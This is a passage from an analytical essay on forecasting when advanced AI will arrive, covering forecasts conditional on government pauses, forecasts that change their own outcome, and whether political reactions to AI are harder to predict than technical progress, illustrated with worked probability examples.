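"If nobody slows down" can also refer either to a world where governments never intervene or only to the cases where they choose not to. The chances differ for the same reason that companies' pauses can appear to cause accidents. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a superhuman researcher would arrive in 2027 with 80% probability if it is fast and 10% if it is slow. If no government ever intervened, the chance would be 45%. If governments instead intervene in 60% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, the chance is only 32% in the cases where they do nothing, because progress in those cases is usually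 slow. Planners deciding whether to intervene need the 45% figure, but a forecaster scored only when nobody intervenes would do better to answer 32%.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. This suits forecasts of AI dates better than a single number, as long as the question specifies which of these two meanings applies.

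### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can affect whether it comes true. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and list it among the limitations of current methods. A forecast of human-level AI in 2027 might help bring that about by attracting investors and making rivals hurry. It might also frighten a government into stopping the work.

Some of the best-known forecasts come from people who are trying to bring about the second outcome. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published proposals for regulating the pace of AI development in the US, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. The November update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If this happens, there will probably be no superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the forecast will look wrong to anyone who forgets that it was conditional.

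Publishing a forecast can make it inaccurate if the forecast affects the chance of a slowdown. Suppose human-level AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and no chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown equals whatever probability the forecaster publishes. Publishing 60% lowers the true chance to 24% (0.6 × 0.4). The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is 37.5%, the solution to p = 0.6 × (1 − p). A forecaster who cares only about calibration should publish 37.5%, but a government deciding whether to act needs to know the 60% chance of arrival without a slowdown.

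Most forecasters have too little influence for this to matter much, but it matters more for a few well-known groups and for AI companies, whose executives make predictions about technology they also control. Forecasters can avoid most of the difficulty by publishing one probability that assumes a slowdown and another that assumes none, instead of one combined number.

### Is politics harder to forecast than technology?

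If decisions affect the dates, AI forecasters also have to forecast politics. Nardo argues that people with good records on AI are poorly prepared for this, because they did well by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. They have no such line to predict whether job losses will cause a populist backlash, whether the US and China will negotiate over AI, or who will influence President Trump's views on it.

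Nardo's main evidence is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, from 2021. It correctly described chatbots reasoning in notes to themselves and talking about their feelings, and AI assistants becoming widespread by 2026. It was wrong about a large surge in AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological versions, and AI censorship sorting people into bubbles. Kokotajlo also says he was probably wrong that AI would shift people's political views. *AI 2027* was similarly wrong that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

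This division isn't exact. Nardo's successes include an economic forecast, that AI revenue would cover the cost of large training runs by 2023. The scenario's date for AI beating people at Diplomacy was a technical forecast, but it was three years too late. Whether AI can change political views also depends partly on AI's abilities. Even so, the failures Nardo lists mostly concern how people and institutions would respond to AI, and so many such errors in one scenario are some evidence that these responses are harder to predict.

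Nardo adds that *AI 2027* was less precise than the earlier scenario, even though a team spent months on it and it looked only two years ahead. Kokotajlo wrote the earlier scenario alone over a weekend, and it looked five years ahead. The later work gives wide ranges of dates, which also depend on whether laboratories agree to slow down. Nardo attributes this loss of precision to the growing importance of politics. But AI forecasters have often given ranges that were too narrow, so the wider ones may simply be an improvement.

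Superforecasters earned their record in politics, which partly answers Nardo. Nardo's examples come from scenarios written by AI specialists, so they don't show how superforecasters would have done on the same subjects. Several of Nardo's questions could become ordinary forecasting questions. "Will the US and China negotiate?" could become "Will the two governments hold formal talks on AI by 30 June?", and a forecaster could take a base rate from earlier talks on arms or trade. "How will Democrats think about extinction risk?" is harder to convert, but forecasters could start by predicting how Democrats will vote on particular bills.

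However, forecasters' track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within months, and from a period when AI had little effect on politics. Nardo thinks politicians hardly reacted to AI until mid-2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model got their attention. Forecasters have few earlier reactions to use for a base rate, and the next one may depend on an advance or accident that they also have to predict.

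Suppose a law restricting AI development has a 60% chance of passing next year if there is a serious AI incident first, and a 5% chance if there isn't. A forecaster who gives the incident a 10% chance should give the law a 10.5% chance. If the chance of an incident is really 40%, the law's chance is 27%. The forecaster's estimate is then too low by a factor of about two and a half, even if they judged Congress correctly, because they underestimated the chance of an incident. Superforecasters could estimate how likely the law is to pass with and without an incident, and leave the chance of an incident to people who follow the technology closely.
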